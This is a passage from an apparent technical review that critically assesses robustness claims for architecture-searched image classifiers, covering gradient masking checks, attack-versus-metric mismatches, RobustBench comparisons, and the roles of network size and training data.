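Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search space does not cause the vulnerability and that better search algorithms could find robust networks in it. The random cells varied a lot under PGD, with a standard deviation of 4.70 points, so the standard error of their average is about 2.4 points. Their average leads PC-DARTS by only twice that. The ensembles varied much less (0.35 points) but were still less robust than a plain ResNet-18.

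In the table, PGD accuracy falls almost steadily as clean accuracy rises, so the networks' order may reflect how closely each one fitted its training images rather than how its layers are connected. Unlike random sampling, the searches chose cells for clean accuracy.

Searched networks sometimes did better than hand-designed ones. On Flowers-102, a collection of 8,189 flower photographs, DARTS reached 19.29% accuracy under PGD and beat four of the five hand-designed networks, all but VGG-16 (27.59%). On ImageNet, the most robust network was EfficientNet-B4, from a family that starts with a searched network and enlarges it by a fixed rule. Accuracy under PGD in this family rose to 16.99% at 19 million parameters, then fell to 11.20% at 66 million. Devaguptapu and colleagues take this to mean that increasing a network's size improves robustness only up to a point. But they used 224 × 224 images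 throughout, while the EfficientNet rule enlarges the images along with the network, so the largest versions were given smaller images than they were designed for.

The main problem is that most of these accuracies are implausibly high for networks with standard training. NSGA-Net, for example, kept 11.1% accuracy under PGD-10 here but 0.0% under PGD-20 in *NERO-Net*.

### How gradient masking inflates robust accuracy

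Gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, occurs when perturbations can fool a network but its gradients do not lead an attacker to them. Measured robust accuracy is then too high because the attack misses these perturbations.

Gradient-based attacks can fail against very confident networks because rounding can erase the gradients. They can also fail when the loss is strongly curved, which mainly affects single-step attacks such as FGSM. This curvature may explain why NSGA-Net had 66.08% accuracy under FGSM in the CIFAR-10 tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues but fell behind ResNet-18 under PGD, a multi-step attack.

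Some networks also contain steps without a useful gradient. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. It computes some of these class features from the labels it has just predicted for the current batch, and those labels change abruptly or not at all. Wang warns that ordinary gradient attacks would therefore give a false sense of security. The paper proposes testing the classifier with AutoAttack and with attacks made on several substitute models, including the original classifier without the new part.

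Wu and colleagues checked NAS-RobBench-201 for masking with a list of signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. If gradients are informative, then:

- an attack with many steps succeeds more often than a single-step one;
- an attack that uses gradients succeeds more often than one that does not;
- a larger budget increases the success rate, up to 100% when there is no limit;
- random perturbations do not fool the network where gradient attacks fail.

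The third sign is useful because we know the correct result in advance: an attacker with a budget of 128/255 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The most robust cell with all six edges passed this check, as its PGD accuracy fell from 48.26% at 8/255 to 17.74% at 16/255, 0.83% at 32/255 and zero from 64/255 upwards.

The ImageNet results of Devaguptapu and colleagues fail a similar check. APGD with ten restarts should be stronger than PGD-10, but it left ResNet-18 with 21.65% accuracy, compared with 2.41% under PGD, and the other ten networks in that comparison show the same reversal. This may be because these are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. An attack that stops once the true class no longer scores highest can leave it in second place. If so, the APGD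 figures reflect a mismatch between the attack and the metric. On CIFAR-10, PGD and APGD agree within two points, but both follow gradients, so gradient masking could make both overestimate robustness. Square Attack would have been a better check because it doesn't use gradients.

Results for adversarially trained networks need the same scrutiny. On SVHN, Feng and colleagues report 76.67% accuracy for the WsrNAS network under FGSM and 84.20% under PGD-20. PGD-20, which takes twenty steps, should not be a weaker attack than FGSM, which takes one, so either the network masks its gradients or one of the figures is wrong.

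### Larger networks and more data

The gains from architecture search look small beside the best results for adversarially trained networks in general. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* examines the 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 that RobustBench lists for a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their accuracy averages 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model, a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, reaches 93.6% and 75.28%.

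The ZCPRob network, at 49.97%, is 3.5 points below the average of these models and 25.3 points below the leader, a gap about 17 times its lead over P-DARTS. The leader is also 8 points more accurate on unmodified images.

The leader, a WideResNet-94-16, has about 370 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the ZCPRob network. This estimate counts 18*C*² weights per block, where *C* is the number of channels. The network has 15 blocks in each of its three stages, with 256, 512 and 1,024 channels.

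*VanillaBench* does not separate the effects of size, training data and architecture, but results from Huang, Lu and colleagues allow a rough estimate:

| Change | Main difference | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | Seven times the parameters | 1.1 points |
| WRN-70-16 to RobustResNet-A4 | Better block and proportions | 3.5 points |
| WRN-70-16 to the RobustBench leader | 1.4 times the parameters, other data and training | 22.5 points |

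The networks in the last row belong to the same family and are similar in size. Neither architecture nor size alone can plausibly explain a gap of 22.5 points, so most of it must come from the data and the training method. Teams near the top of RobustBench commonly add millions of images made by a generative model to the 50,000 real ones. Size probably helps more with these added images than without them, because a large network can learn more from additional data before it overfits.

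It is unclear whether a better architecture would still help with that much data. Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-28-10 lost most of its advantage when only the training method changed. A controlled test would train ResNet-18, P-DARTS and a robustness-aware network, each at two sizes, with and without synthetic images, using the same training recipe. This would require 12 combinations, far fewer than most searches evaluate.

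### Small networks of a fixed size

Defenders of architecture search can reply that the leading network is too large for many devices. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, while the ZCPRob network takes up 14 megabytes. Someone designing for a small device needs the most robust network that fits, so a comparison with the leading network doesn't help them.

The comparison by Feng and colleagues partly supports this reply. The ZCPRob network and P-DARTS have the same number of parameters and need almost the same computation (556 and 551 million operations per image), so size does not explain the difference between them. Both are far more robust than ResNet-18, although they have less than a third of its parameters.

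The searched networks probably do not save computation as well. Feng and colleagues list only 38 million operations for ResNet-18, which would mean that the searched networks need 15 times as many. That count fits the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which reduces the image to a quarter of its height and width before the first stage. The version that researchers usually train on CIFAR-10 keeps the full size and needs about 556 million operations. ResNet-18's clean accuracy of 84.09% suggests that the table uses the CIFAR-10 version. If so, the searched networks need less storage but about the same computation.

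The reply is weaker against simple design rules. In the scaling experiment of Huang, Wang and colleagues, a wide residual network with a narrow last stage and only 4.3 million parameters had more than 53% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 52.75% for the ZCPRob network with 3.4 million. The training recipes differ, but a rule that needs no search is at least competitive at this size. Among the NAS-RobBench-201 networks, which are also small, a local search guided by PGD gained only 0.3 points over one guided by clean accuracy.

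Speed is a better argument for searching. A ZCPRob search takes about 24 minutes on one GPU, so even a half-point gain in robust accuracy would be worthwhile if it were reliable. To test the defenders' claim that search matters most for small networks, researchers could compare a searched network, the best of ten random networks and a residual network scaled by rule, each at 1, 3, 10 and 30 million parameters and with the same training. If the claim is right, the searched network's lead should shrink as the networks grow.
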